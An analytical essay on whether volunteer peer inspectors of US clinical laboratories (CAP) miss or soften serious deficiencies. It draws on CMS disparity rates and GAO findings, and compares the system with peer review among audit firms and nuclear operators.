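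CAP's current page for inspectors describes on-site inspections but doesn't mention virtual ones, so fully virtual inspections may have become rare or ended. CAP still offers advance document review, in which inspectors read a laboratory's records in short sessions during the two weeks before they visit. CAP expects them to spend as long on this as they would have spent reading on site, which leaves more of the inspection day for watching people work. But the inspection leader and the laboratory director have to agree on dates for the review, so a laboratory that chooses it can't also have a surprise inspection.

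### Too little checking, or too much

Critics of peer inspection can fairly object that volunteers still do the first inspection, and usually the only one. CAP also hasn't done much about the GAO's complaint that team leaders bring their own employees. Its page for inspectors encourages them to get their staff trained and onto their teams. This helps employees learn and makes teams easier to assemble, but it doesn't address the pressure employees can face from their boss.

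CAP could address some of this with fairly small changes. It could stop telling teams about internal validation inspections before the staff inspector arrives, and it could require one team member to come from a different laboratory. Both changes would cause some awkwardness, and the second would make scheduling harder.

People who value the collegial visit might make the opposite complaint, that each new check makes inspectors behave more like officials. The best example is the rule that lets CAP convert an inspector's recommendation into a deficiency. An inspector who knows this may happen will hesitate to write down friendly advice. She may give it in conversation instead, where CAP can't see it, or keep it to herself, and then the laboratory loses the help that was supposed to justify using peers.

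There is little evidence of how often either happens. CAP still presents inspections as an exchange between colleagues. In 2018 it wrote that a team "may share ideas" with the laboratory, and by 2023 it had changed this to "typically shares ideas". An internal validation inspection needn't spoil that exchange, since the staff inspector can discuss a disputed requirement with the volunteers and both may learn something. Surprise visits probably harmed it more, because they made it harder to have the right people present.

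The first complaint seems stronger. A laboratory that misses out on friendly advice can get it from a course or by phoning CAP, but a dangerous fault that inspectors overlook may go unnoticed until the next team comes two years later. CAP's choices since 2023 have nevertheless favoured smoother visits. It asked the Joint Commission to allow advance notice for the laboratories that still had only an hour's warning, and so gave up one of the few checks on the laboratory itself that didn't depend on what the inspectors chose to write.

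## Do peer inspectors miss or soften serious deficiencies?

Peer inspections miss some serious deficiencies. Government inspectors revisit some of CAP's laboratories soon after a peer team has left, and in some of them they find serious deficiencies that the peers did not report. It is harder to establish whether peers miss more than paid inspectors would, and harder still to tell whether a peer failed to notice a deficiency or noticed it and let it go.

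### The rate of disparity

CMS measures how often an accreditor misses serious deficiencies by its "rate of disparity" (42 CFR Part 493). A validation inspection counts against the accreditor when government inspectors find a condition-level deficiency, the accreditor cited nothing comparable, and it is reasonable to conclude that the deficiency already existed when the accreditor's team visited. The rate is the percentage of all CMS validation inspections of the accreditor's laboratories that count against it. If it reaches 20 per cent, CMS increases its scrutiny of the accreditor with a "deeming authority review", according to CAP's magazine, CAP TODAY (2015).

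Suppose government inspectors revisit 200 laboratories and find condition-level deficiencies in 40. The accreditor had cited something comparable in 16 of the 40 and missed the fault in the other 24. The rate of disparity is

24 ÷ 200 = 12 per cent,

which is comfortably below the threshold. But only 40 laboratories had a serious fault to find, and the accreditor missed it in

24 ÷ 40 = 60 per cent

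of them. The other 160 laboratories make the accreditor look better in the first calculation, although its inspectors had nothing serious to find there. Put another way, the rate of disparity is the share of laboratories with a serious fault multiplied by the share of those that the accreditor missed, or 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The same published rate can therefore describe very different inspectors.

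| Laboratories with a serious fault, out of 200 | Laboratories where the accreditor missed it | Rate of disparity | Share of faulty laboratories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 12% | 24% |
| 40 | 24 | 12% | 60% |
| 24 | 24 | 12% | 100% |
| 12 | 12 | 6% | 100% |

The accreditor in the last row missed every serious fault, yet it has the lowest disparity rate in the table. This could happen in practice. State inspectors reported condition-level deficiencies in 6.3 per cent of their laboratories in 2004. If an accreditor had similar laboratories and never cited anything serious, its disparity rate would be about 6.3 per cent, less than a third of the threshold. Even common faults turn up in few laboratories. In 2024, inspectors cited 417 laboratories, or 2.6 per cent, for test reports that lacked some of the required patient and laboratory details, a fault on CMS's list of frequent deficiencies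 for that year.

The 60 per cent may also be too high, because laboratories correct faults between the two visits. Suppose 60 of the 200 laboratories had a serious fault when the accreditor came. It cited 36 of them, and 20 of those corrected the fault before the government's inspectors arrived. The inspectors would then find 40 laboratories with serious faults, made up of the 24 the accreditor had missed and the 16 it had cited that had not yet corrected them. The accreditor would seem to have missed 60 per cent (24 out of 40) when it had really missed 40 per cent (24 out of 60). CAP gives laboratories 30 days to respond and the government can come up to 90 days after CAP, so laboratories probably often correct faults before the second visit. The rate of disparity would be 12 per cent (24 out of 200) either way, which is one advantage of the official formula.

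### CAP's rate

In fiscal year 2013, government inspectors revisited 103 of CAP's laboratories and found a disparity rate of 17 per cent (17 or 18 laboratories), according to CAP TODAY. CAP's rate was normally under 10 per cent, and Michael Datto, vice-chair of its Accreditation Committee, said the new level was getting "a bit uncomfortable". The figure is probably reliable, because CAP had no reason to exaggerate the problem in its own magazine.

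With so few laboratories, chance matters a good deal. If CAP's true rate had been 10 per cent, a sample of 103 would include 17 or more misses only about 3 per cent of the time. But CMS had been checking accreditors this way for more than two decades, so one unlucky sample wouldn't be very surprising. Chance also affects whether CMS reviews an accreditor. An accreditor with a true rate of 17 per cent would reach the 20 per cent review threshold about one year in five.

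The change may also have come from government inspectors checking some things more closely, which can raise an accreditor's rate even if its own inspectors have not gotten worse. Missing personnel documents had been a leading issue in validation inspections since 2008, when CMS was just beginning to cite laboratories for them.

CAP TODAY does not report how many laboratories the government found to have a condition-level deficiency, so the share that CAP missed is unknown. At least 17 per cent must have had one. If exactly 17 per cent did, CAP missed them all, and if 34 per cent did, it missed half. Either way, serious deficiencies were much more common in these laboratories than in the ones that states inspected in 2004, possibly because CAP's laboratories were worse or larger, or because the government inspected them more thoroughly.

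CMS renewed CAP's approval for six years in March 2015 and again in March 2021. The renewals suggest that CMS was satisfied overall, but they add little evidence about missed faults, because an accreditor can miss many and still stay under the threshold.

The figure for 2013 is old, and CMS publishes new ones slowly. It must report the validation results to Congress every year, but the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), posted in September 2025, covers fiscal year 2021. CMS attributed the delay to the pandemic and said that its next report would cover 2022 to 2024. Accreditors don't have to wait for CMS. AABB (2025), which began as an association of blood banks, has published a summary comparing what state inspectors found on validation visits with what its assessors had found. CAP could do the same, and could report how many laboratories had serious faults and how many of those it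 missed.

### Why joint visits rarely find missed faults

Government inspectors carry out validation inspections either independently, after the accreditor's team has left, or simultaneously, while that team is in the laboratory. The GAO compared the results for all six accreditors that CMS had approved at the time.

| Fiscal year | Validation inspections | Found a missed condition-level deficiency | Of these, simultaneous | Of these, independent |
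|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 227 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2000 | 265 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 2001 | 214 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2002 | 317 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| 2003 | 348 | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| Total | 1,371 | 64 | 6 | 58 |

The GAO emphasized that 91 per cent of the inspections that found a missed deficiency were independent. This is weak evidence that independent inspections were better at finding them, because CMS couldn't tell the GAO how many inspections of each kind took place. If 91 per cent of all the inspections were independent, the two kinds would have been equally likely to find a missed deficiency.

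The three largest accreditors gave the GAO estimates of the share of inspections that were simultaneous, though partly for later years. COLA's estimate was 9 per cent, CAP's 11 per cent and the Joint Commission's 33 per cent. The table is consistent with both the lowest and the highest estimate. If 9 per cent of the 1,371 inspections were simultaneous, about 4.9 per cent of those found a missed deficiency, against 4.6 per cent of the independent ones, which is no real difference. If 33 per cent were simultaneous, the figures would be 1.3 and 6.3 per cent, a big difference.

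The GAO had much better evidence about state inspectors, whose work federal inspectors check in the same two ways, and CMS knew the totals for these inspections. Between 1999 and 2003, federal inspectors made 826 simultaneous visits and found a missed condition-level deficiency on one. They made 274 independent visits and found missed deficiencies on 13, or 4.7 per cent. (The GAO's text gives one fewer case than its table, which makes no difference here.) At the independent rate, they would have found missed deficiencies on about 39 of the simultaneous visits.

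One likely reason, which the GAO raised, is that people inspect more carefully when someone is watching. If so, the state inspectors really did miss less on joint visits. The other reason is that the two teams talk. CMS's guidance encouraged them to discuss their findings before presenting them to the laboratory, and CMS saw it as a learning experience if an accreditor's inspector added a deficiency that a state inspector had noticed. This is good for the laboratory's patients, since the deficiency gets into the report, but it also keeps the miss out of the statistics because the two reports then agree.

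The effect is not specific to peer inspectors, because the inspectors in the 826 joint visits were state employees. It still affects how far anyone can rely on CAP's internal validation, which is also a joint visit.

CMS rejected the GAO's advice to make nearly all validation inspections of accreditors independent, and it has since tried joint visits again. Plunkett's *CMS Restarting Pilot Project Putting Agency Surveyors Side-by-Side with AO Teams* describes a pilot that CMS resumed after suspending non-urgent validation visits during the pandemic. It isn't clear that the pilot included laboratories.

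### Peers and paid inspectors

In a rough comparison using the GAO's figures, accreditors did about as well as state inspectors at finding serious deficiencies, or slightly worse. On independent visits, federal inspectors found that state inspectors had missed a condition-level deficiency in 4.7 per cent of laboratories. The equivalent figure for accreditors was between about 4.6 and 6.3 per cent, depending on how many visits were simultaneous.

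This is mildly reassuring about accreditors but not about peers, because two of the three accreditors that dominate the figures, COLA and the Joint Commission, employed their inspectors. CAP's volunteers could have missed many more serious faults than the other accreditors' inspectors, or many fewer, and the combined total would not show it. The checkers also differed, since federal staff checked the states and state staff checked the accreditors. CMS checked its state agencies lightly, aiming to revisit 1 per cent of their laboratories against 5 per cent of the accreditors'. In Michigan it made no validation visits in four of the five years.

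Accreditors miss serious faults outside laboratories too. CMS found that accreditors of healthcare facilities missed a significant number of condition-level deficiencies in the physical environment, according to PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*. These accreditors include the Joint Commission, which uses paid surveyors. Checking a fire door takes different expertise from checking a blood analyser, so the finding doesn't help compare peer inspectors with employed ones in laboratories. But it makes it unlikely that paying inspectors a salary would be enough to solve the problem.

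In APHL's more recent survey of public health laboratories, the 28 laboratories that CMS had inspected reported 194 citations, an average of 6.9 each. Twelve that CAP or another accreditor had inspected reported 42, an average of 3.5 each. The government's inspectors look about twice as strict on these figures.

But APHL also reported some averages for CAP alone, and they show the opposite result. In quality systems, the part of the regulations that covers validating test methods and correcting errors, laboratories inspected by CAP reported an average of eight ordinary citations and one condition-level citation. The averages were 5.4 and 0.5 for laboratories inspected by CMS, and 1.2 and 0.2 for those inspected by the other accreditors. So CAP's inspectors apparently cited more than the government did, and the other accreditors brought the combined figure down. However, CAP's averages come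 from at most four laboratories, and one bad laboratory could account for most of the difference. They still make the combined figure poor evidence that CAP's peer inspectors are lenient, though they don't establish that the inspectors are strict.

### Other reasons why two inspections disagree

Part of any disparity comes from the laboratories themselves. CAP accredits many of the largest, and a large laboratory gives inspectors more chances to miss something. Suppose that in any one section there is a 3 per cent chance of a serious fault that the inspectors overlook. In a laboratory with one section, the chance of a disparity is 3 per cent. In a laboratory with eight, it is

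1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22 per cent.

Inspectors who visited university hospitals would then trigger a federal review, while equally good inspectors who visited doctors' offices would look excellent. CAP's staff make this argument, and it is fair, but a patient at the university hospital still faces more missed faults.

Organizations also disagree about what counts as serious. The GAO found that 8 per cent of the federal requirements were condition-level, while COLA classed 20 per cent of its own requirements as serious, CAP 80 per cent and the Joint Commission all of them. When CAP and COLA tried matching their 2004 findings to the federal conditions, they found that between 56 and 68 per cent of their laboratories had a deficiency under at least one condition, compared with 6.3 per cent of laboratories inspected by the states. Both accreditors admitted that this method exaggerated the number of laboratories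 with serious problems, so the figures do not show that they were about ten times as strict as the government.

Even when both teams find something wrong in the same file, they may cite different deficiencies. Amy Daniels, who managed CAP's investigations, told CAP TODAY that the deficiencies "have to match exactly". If CAP cites a laboratory for not assessing an employee's competence and the government cites it for having no proof of the same employee's qualifications, CMS records a disparity.

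The time between the two visits can make peer inspectors look worse or better than they were. A new fault may appear in those weeks, and although CMS should exclude it, inspectors can't always tell how old a fault is. The laboratory also gets about a week's notice of the government's visit, so it can fix some faults first. The visits also differ in length. Daniels said that CAP might send 12 people for one day where the government sends three for a week. If a week means five days, the total work is similar, at 12 person-days against 15, but an inspector who stays all week can ask for a missing document on Monday and still be there when it arrives on Wednesday.

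CMS told CAP that it generally picks laboratories at random but may add one that is due for a CAP inspection if someone has complained about it. Such laboratories probably have more faults to miss, so including them would raise CAP's rate.

Finally, inspectors of the same kind also disagree. Among the 33 states that inspected more than 100 laboratories, 16 reported condition-level deficiencies in fewer than 5 per cent of them in 2004, and six in more than 10 per cent. Officials in two states told the GAO that they had written their own checklists so that their inspectors would all look at the critical points. Inconsistency was still a concern in APHL's survey, where nine of the 31 comments about recent inspections were about consistency and subjectivity, including differing interpretations among CMS's own inspectors. Two government teams inspecting the same laboratory would presumably produce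 some disparities too, so CAP's disparities are evidence against its volunteers only to the extent that they exceed that level.

### Missing a fault, excusing it or softening it

The disparity rate combines cases in which the inspector missed a fault, saw it but wrote nothing, or recorded it only as a recommendation. These failures need different remedies. Inspectors need more time or training if they are missing faults, and more distance from the laboratory if they are excusing colleagues.

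CAP TODAY has the most evidence about faults that inspectors never saw. Government inspectors check that every employee's file contains proof of education and experience, while CAP's inspectors usually check a sample. If one file out of 300 is incomplete, an inspector who reads 30 chosen at random has a one in ten chance of finding it. In APHL's survey, laboratories inspected by CMS reported 22 personnel citations, about 0.8 per laboratory, while the 12 inspected by accreditors reported two, about 0.2 per laboratory. Checking a sample instead of every file could explain the accreditors' lower rate.

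New tests are a more worrying example, because a test the laboratory has not properly validated can give patients wrong results. A molecular laboratory may have introduced six tests in two years, each with its own validation study. Datto pointed out that federal reviewers of new tests take weeks or longer, while CAP's inspectors were "trying to squeeze all that into an afternoon". Sometimes the inspectors don't know that the laboratory has added a test.

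A team of employees with one day would have the same difficulty, so these misses come from short visits and not directly from the use of peers. But longer visits are hard to staff with peers, because few hospitals would release 12 people for a week to inspect somebody else's laboratory.

An inspector may see a fault and not cite it because of an honest disagreement about whether it is a deficiency. Linda Palicki, another CAP manager, gave the example of a laboratory that doesn't follow a manufacturer's instructions to the letter. The government might cite the laboratory, while CAP's team might consider what it did sufficient. An inspector may also not cite a fault out of sympathy, as some of the inspectors the GAO interviewed implied. In both cases the report omits the fault, so the validation results are the same as if the inspector had missed it.

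CAP's inspectors cite laboratory directors less readily than government inspectors do, and it is hard to tell whether this reflects judgement or leniency. When government inspectors find a fault, they often also cite the director for poor oversight, while CAP's inspectors usually wait until they see a wider problem. Desiree Carlson, who chaired CAP's complaints committee, said that the government tended to "double bill", but she also thought that citing the director more often was the most important change CAP's inspectors could make to match the government's findings. CAP's practice is defensible, since one missing diploma hardly proves that a director has neglected the laboratory. But pathologists who were reluctant to blame another pathologist would behave the same way. CAP could test this by comparing how often its volunteers and its staff inspectors cite directors in similar laboratories.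 If the staff inspectors were equally restrained, CAP's policy would be the better explanation.

Recommendations are easier to study because they leave a written record. In 2015 a CAP working group was reviewing the validation data for ways to help volunteers recognize when a recommendation should have been a deficiency. CAP could calculate what proportion of each year's disparities peer teams had recorded as recommendations. A high proportion would mean that inspectors were finding serious faults and softening them, but a low one would be harder to interpret because inspectors can also give advice aloud.

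Paid inspectors also soften serious deficiencies. Officials in one state told the GAO that their inspectors preferred to cite several lesser deficiencies instead of one condition-level deficiency, because they could then use the state's sanctions and avoid the slower federal process. These inspectors had seen the problem and had no colleague to protect, but the federal figures would still show no serious deficiency.

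Reporting a serious fault doesn't guarantee a serious response either. Between 1998 and 2004, state inspectors found the same condition-level deficiency on consecutive inspections in 274 laboratories, and more than twice in 24 of them. CMS imposed sanctions on only 30 of the 274. In the same period it proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 laboratories and imposed them on 501. Most of the rest avoided sanctions by correcting their faults within the time allowed. The GAO also tried to find out how accreditors dealt with repeated faults, but CMS's information was scattered among its regional offices. A laboratory that keeps repeating a reported fault needs firmer enforcement, and better inspectors wouldn't help much.

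### How to isolate the effect of using peers

A fair test would randomly assign similar laboratories to a team of volunteers or a team of employees. Both teams would have the same size, time, checklist and specialist knowledge, and would give the same notice. A third team, which didn't know which type of team had come first, would inspect each laboratory within a few days, before the laboratory had corrected anything. The volunteers could also be chosen at random from nearby or distant laboratories. If volunteers from nearby missed more than those from far away, personal ties would be the likely cause. If both groups missed more than the employees, lack of practice would be a better explanation.

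Such a trial would have to be large, because most laboratories have no serious fault to miss. Suppose employees miss 40 per cent of serious faults and volunteers miss 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 95 laboratories with a serious fault in each group. If one laboratory in five has such a fault, they would need about 475 laboratories in each group, or 950 in total. The government revisits between 80 and 120 of CAP's laboratories a year, so at that pace the trial would take eight to twelve years.

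Planting faults would make it quicker. With the director's agreement, researchers could add records for an invented patient, including, say, a dangerous result that nobody reported to the doctor. Every laboratory would then have at least one fault to find, and researchers would know what it was, which would make this a kind of proficiency testing for inspectors. It would also avoid relying on the third team, which misses things too. The GAO noted that both CAP and the state had failed to detect the falsified records at Maryland General. If one of those inspections had been used to validate the other, CMS would have recorded no disagreement over those records.

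Researchers could more cheaply separate what inspectors notice from what they report by giving volunteers and employees the same laboratory records and asking them first to list everything wrong, then to write the report they would submit. Inspectors would have missed any fault they didn't list, and softened any they listed but left out of the report or turned into a recommendation. But an exercise on paper would leave out the presence of the laboratory's director and of the inspector's own boss, which may be what makes inspectors lenient.

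CAP told the GAO in 2006 that it planned to have independent teams reinspect some laboratories to see how consistent its inspections were. If the second team had not seen the first team's report, these reinspections would have shown how often two groups of volunteers disagree, a baseline that the government's figures lack. CAP's internal validation is more limited, covering only 20 requirements.

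## Can competitors judge each other fairly?

Two hospital laboratories in the same city may compete for the same doctors' business and the same scarce technologists, and CAP allows one to inspect the other. The GAO worried that neighbours would be too lenient. A rival might also be too harsh, or learn something commercially useful. CAP publishes too little to show which of these happens most often, but US audit firms reviewed each other for nearly 25 years and published the results. In those reviews, competitors were harsher than other reviewers. The more serious problem was that firms could choose their reviewers.

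### What CAP forbids

The College of American Pathologists doesn't let inspectors have close personal, family, business or professional relationships with anyone in the laboratory they inspect. Inspectors can't accept any gifts, including services and entertainment. They also can't work or consult for the laboratory, exchange business referrals with it, or discuss doing any of these things. Before the inspection, team leaders sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest.

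Inspectors also can't ask about fees or other business matters, presumably including marketing plans. As a small exception, an inspector may ask indirectly about a part-time laboratory director's contract to check that it meets the institution's needs.

CAP does not treat competition as a conflict of interest. It says it believes inspectors will be objective "regardless of whether they are in competition" with the laboratory. This is more an expression of trust than a safeguard, but banning competitors would exclude many of the nearest inspection teams and, in a small specialty, might exclude nearly everyone who understands the tests.

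CAP relies instead on the laboratory to object. The laboratory learns the team leader's name and institution in advance, and can report a perceived conflict to CAP's staff, to a commissioner, or on a form that comes with the self-inspection materials. The commissioners can then recommend a different team. This should work well against a hostile inspector, but it does nothing about a friendly one, because no laboratory will report an inspector for favoring it.

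### Four ways to be unfair

| Danger | CAP's main protection | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Favour to a friend | Ban on close relationships, with a signed statement | Inspectors judge for themselves what counts as close |
| Mercy in hope of mercy | CAP chooses the team leader | The conflict-of-interest rules don't mention return visits |
| Harshness to a rival | The laboratory can object to the inspector and challenge the findings | The laboratory may not know what a team member stands to gain |
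| Use of what was learned | Findings are confidential and business questions are banned | Inspectors can copy a rival's methods |

The risk that two laboratories will go easy on each other depends on how many laboratories CAP can choose from. Suppose a laboratory has 11 others of similar size nearby and has just inspected one of them. If CAP picked the laboratory's next inspectors at random from those 11, the chance that they came from the one it had just inspected would be one in eleven. With 100 laboratories to choose from, the chance would be one in 100. With only five organizations in all, roughly the number of leading AI developers, it would be one in four.

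Pathologists can go easy on each other even if they don't expect the same person to inspect them in return. Because of CAP's duty to inspect, almost every team leader also runs a laboratory that somebody will inspect. If most leaders in a region forgive incomplete records, a strict one gains nothing personally and may become known as harsh. Rules about pairs of laboratories can't prevent this leniency, because it arises without any agreement between them.

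Fear of retaliation has a similar effect. The most frightening form is a lawsuit, and CAP's bylaws cover volunteers' legal costs if someone sues them over work they did in good faith. But the bylaws can't protect an inspector from losing referrals or from awkward encounters with colleagues at state pathology meetings.

The last danger is hard to separate from the benefit of inspectors taking ideas back to their own laboratories. A better way to label tubes is harmless to share, but an unpublished method for speeding up a cancer test might win a laboratory its customers. CAP's rules are clearest about patients' information, which inspectors must promise to use only for the inspection. For other findings, the rules limit whom inspectors may tell, but an inspector can copy a method without telling anyone where it came from. Poaching staff is easier to police, since inspectors are not allowed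 to discuss jobs with a laboratory.

### What confidentiality protects and hides

CAP's inspectors may not discuss findings outside the inspection, or disclose them to anyone unconnected with accreditation without documented consent. This makes it easier for a supervisor to admit that the night shift has been struggling, because a competing hospital's sales staff shouldn't learn of it and tell doctors. The rule also gives inspectors from competing laboratories less reason to be harsh. They can't advertise the deficiencies they cite, so their own laboratory gains customers only if the inspected one loses its accreditation or spends heavily on corrections.

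But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how severe the inspectors are. They can't tell whether teams from competing laboratories cite more deficiencies than other teams do in similar laboratories, or whether laboratories that supply many inspectors receive gentler reports. CAP has the information to answer both questions. It could publish the averages without naming any laboratory, which would do little to reduce candour.

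### CAP's own interests

Rules for inspectors don't address CAP's own interests. CAP is a society of pathologists, and pathologists direct many of the laboratories it judges. The council that oversees its accreditation programmes is responsible both for ensuring that laboratories meet the requirements and for recognizing the pathologist director's role in clinical decisions. These duties are compatible, but a society that promotes the standing of laboratory directors may be reluctant to decide that one of them is failing. CAP's teams cite directors less readily than government inspectors do, though there are innocent explanations for this.

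CAP also earns money from the laboratories it inspects. Its accreditation fees for 2025 average about $7,900 for each of its roughly 8,500 laboratories. That is far too little to make CAP protect a dangerous laboratory, especially after the Maryland scandal. At the same average, a hospital chain with 100 laboratories would be worth about $790,000 a year, which is more tempting. The more realistic worry is that CAP might make inspections a little easier for everyone to keep customers.

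Proficiency testing creates another conflict of interest, mainly for laboratories outside the United States. A US laboratory can use any testing programme that CAP accepts, but a laboratory elsewhere must buy CAP's own programme for every test for which CAP offers one. If US regulations don't apply to that laboratory, it must also have been enrolled for at least six months before requesting an accreditation application. CAP can defend this rule because it lets CAP compare laboratories in 60 countries on the same samples, but it also makes accreditation a way of selling proficiency tests. A neutral accreditor would probably accept a good local programme.

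CMS provides some protection within the United States. It approves CAP's checklists, has state inspectors revisit some of the laboratories CAP accredits, and doesn't depend on CAP for money. The equivalent body for accountants did depend on the profession for money.

### How auditors came to review each other

Audit firms, which check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, took up peer review for much the same reason as pathologists. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reviews 47 studies of the system and its replacement. It traces the first reviews between large firms to disciplinary action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. After several corporate collapses, a congressional subcommittee called in 1976 for government inspection of auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's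 main society, responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review programme.

Too few accounting firms joined voluntarily. Large firms supported compulsory review, small ones opposed it, and the AICPA's members voted it down the first time. After the SEC threatened to start its own inspections, the members voted again in January 1988 and accepted it.

Firms that audited public companies had a review every three years. A firm could ask the AICPA for a team, use an association of audit firms, or choose another firm to do the review. More than nine in ten chose another firm. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other. Reviewers interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits. They gave one of four opinions: clean, unmodified but with significant weaknesses, modified because of serious weaknesses, or adverse. The AICPA published the opinions, which allowed researchers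 to study them.

A separate Public Oversight Board, funded by the AICPA, supervised the programme. Lennox and Pittman (2010) mention in *Auditing the auditors* that the AICPA withdrew this funding after a dispute over how much authority the board had. The board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself and closed on 1 May, according to its last annual report (Public Oversight Board, 2002).

### Deloitte's review of Andersen

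By then the Enron scandal had badly damaged the reputation of peer review. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its profits. At about the same time, Deloitte & Touche, one of Andersen's main competitors, finished a peer review of Andersen and gave it an unmodified opinion. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron.

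Deloitte's review examined 240 Andersen audits and included extra checks because of Enron, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticized the documentation of some audits, Andersen's communications with clients' audit committees, and its management representation letters, in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. Deloitte still concluded that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting professional standards.

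Critics could easily believe that Deloitte had protected Andersen. All the large firms stood to lose if Congress gave up on self-regulation, and a damning review would have hastened that. But even a hostile reviewer might have reached the same opinion. The AICPA didn't allow reviewers to test audits that were in litigation, so Deloitte may have been unable to examine the Enron audit, the one that mattered most. Deloitte was also judging the whole firm's system, and one terrible audit doesn't prove that a large firm's system is bad.

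Löhlein also cites experiments that found reviewers usually become harsher once they know about a bad outcome. Deloitte knew about Enron and still passed Andersen. It was therefore probably not too harsh on its rival, but one case doesn't show how common leniency was.

### Did the reviews contain real information?

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, leaving out Andersen's. They counted the public companies that each audit firm gained or lost in the year after its review, but only when a company had dismissed its auditor, because good auditors sometimes resign from risky clients.

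| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 4.9% | 29.3% |

Companies seem to have believed the reviews. The opinions had no significant association with client changes in the year before publication, which suggests that clients weren't just leaving firms they already knew were bad. Clients also responded only to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves.

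They were probably right to respond. Audit firms whose clients the SEC had pursued for materially misleading accounts were less likely to have clean peer-review opinions. Löhlein also describes a study of a liability insurer's records that found an association between the number of weaknesses reported in a firm's reviews and audit failures. Other studies he covers found no link between peer review and better audits. Nearly two-thirds of companies' audit committees, who were among the reports' intended readers, didn't consider them when recommending an auditor.

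The strongest support for peer review came from its replacement, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 and which employs its own inspectors. Lennox and Pittman found that the PCAOB started with the firms that peers had marked down. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12.2 per cent had received modified or adverse opinions from peer reviewers, compared with 2.9 per cent in 2005 and none in the next two years. Its inspectors also reported more weaknesses in firms that had done badly in peer review. Competitors and PCAOB inspectors therefore agreed to some extent about which firms were weak.

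### Rivals were harsher

Hilary and Lennox also tested whether competition affected reviewers' opinions. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national firms or if they were within 50 miles of each other. After controlling for the reviewed firm's size and other characteristics, they found that competitors gave significantly worse opinions. By their estimate, a firm with a 45 per cent chance of a clean opinion from a non-competitor would have about a 31 per cent chance from a competitor. When they widened the distance to 150 miles, the effect was about half as large.

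This is the opposite of what the GAO feared from CAP's neighbouring inspectors. One explanation is malice, because a nearby firm might hope to pick up the clients that a bad review drove away. The AICPA published the opinions, and clients acted on them. But the potential gain was usually small, since the typical firm in the sample had only one public client and the reviewer would have had to share any business with every other firm in town.

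The other explanation is that nearby reviewers knew more. *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) compared firms' peer reviews with their later PCAOB reports. Reviewers from the same area as the firm tended to be more negative than the PCAOB, and further analysis suggested that they had more expertise relevant to the firm. Reviewers who knew the firm's industry were also less likely to give a flattering review. A local accountant may know which client has a bad reputation, just as a local pathologist may know which laboratory keeps losing its supervisors.

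Reviewed firms could dispute a review in a letter to the AICPA, but Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found no disagreements. If rivals had been inventing faults, at least one firm should have complained. Some firms may have thought that arguing would look worse than accepting the review, but it seems more likely that competitors reported real weaknesses that other reviewers missed or forgave.

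A less comforting result is that firms that reviewed others received much better opinions themselves. A firm with a 45 per cent chance of a clean opinion would have had about a 67 per cent chance if it also did reviews. This may be because firms tended to choose good firms as reviewers, but leniency towards fellow reviewers would produce the same difference. The study found no direct swaps, so any favour must have been a general leniency towards fellow reviewers, which almost all CAP's team leaders are in a position to show.

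### Firms shopped for kinder reviewers

Lennox and Pittman looked at 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row, to see whether it kept the same reviewer. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69 per cent) changed reviewers, compared with 283 of 881 (32 per cent) after a better opinion. The number of bad opinions was small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

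A reviewer who wanted to be hired again had a reason to be lenient. There was weaker evidence that switching reviewers helped firms, which would probably have received worse opinions if they had made the opposite choice about whether to switch. Anantharaman also found that firms that chose their own reviewers, or chose reviewers they were probably connected to, tended to get better opinions from them than they later got from the PCAOB.

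Firms could also influence the result without a sympathetic reviewer. In a survey that Löhlein cites, almost half admitted working on the selected audit files before handing them over. A fifth could choose which audits the reviewer saw, and most of that fifth chose audits that were unlikely to attract criticism.

CAP's system is better designed in this respect. CAP assigns the team leader, and the team chooses which records to open. A laboratory can object to a leader but can't pick the replacement. The inspectors also lose no business if the laboratory doesn't want them back.

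The change to public inspection had its own drawbacks. Critics of the PCAOB doubted whether full-time inspectors could match the current expertise of practising auditors. Under the law, the PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year, and it gives no overall verdict. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 of its reports and found no statistically detectable response from the firms' clients, which they attributed to the missing information. The public learned less from the new inspectors than from peer reviewers, even though the inspectors were more independent, so replacing peers doesn't solve the problem of secrecy.

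### Nuclear operators and the plants next door

The US nuclear industry combines peers with employees differently. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Its teams mix permanent staff with people on loan from operators and peers from other plants who join for one visit. The permanent staff see many plants and can keep the standards consistent, while the visiting peers know how a control room works today. A peer who wants to go easy on a plant has to persuade the permanent staff, who don't work for a rival or expect an inspection in return.

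INPO has no legal power to close a plant. It grades each one from 1 to 5 and shares the grades with the heads of the other nuclear companies, but not with the public. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO, thought much of its influence came from executives' embarrassment at getting a poor grade in front of their peers. The grades can also affect what a company pays for insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. The operators own that insurer together, so a badly run plant is a financial risk to the people judging it.

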